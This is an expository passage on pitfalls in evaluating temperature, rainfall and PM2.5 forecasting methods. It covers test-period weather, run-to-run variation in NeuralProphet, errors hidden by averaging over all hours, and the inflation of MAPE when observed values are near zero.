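Unusual weather during the test period can dominate the measured error. In the 2018 station study, every method's median temperature error was largest in January 1989, which was unusually warm, and second largest in February 1989, which was unusually cold. All the methods would have looked better if the test had ended in December 1988.

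Papacharalampous (2018) treated 50 temperature and precipitation series from Greece as separate case studies. Each compared two machine learning methods, neural networks and support vector machines, with four classical methods and a naive benchmark. Repeating the comparison on many series shows whether a method performs best regularly or only once, although series from one country share much of their weather.

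Poor fitting can also decide a comparison. Gondal and colleagues ran NeuralProphet, a neural forecasting model, from three random starting points. Without refitting, its mean absolute error was 53.4, 52.4 or 34.9, while Prophet's was 43.9, so a study that used only one run could have reported either model as clearly better. Holt-Winters results can mislead in the same way if the program stops at poor smoothing parameters or the analyst uses the multiplicative form on data close to zero.

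Averages over all hours can also hide the errors that matter most. In the Beijing study, ARIMA had the lowest overall error of the three models without refitting. But in the 158 hours when PM2.5 was above 691 micrograms per cubic metre, its error was 51.0, compared with 32.3 for the first NeuralProphet run. Those hours came from only six weeks, so they aren't enough to establish which model is better in severe pollution. A city that issues health warnings should still score such hours separately.

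Percentage errors exaggerate small misses when the observed value is near zero, as with rainfall in dry months or pollution readings in clean air. If a method forecasts 11 mm of rain and only 1 mm falls, the error is 1,000%. With errors of 40% in the other eleven months, the MAPE for the year is 120%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from a 10 mm miss that few water managers would notice. Gondal and colleagues left out percentage measures for this reason. At a single site, it is usually easier to interpret the mean absolute error in the original units, alongside the same measure for a long-run monthly average and the seasonal naive forecast.
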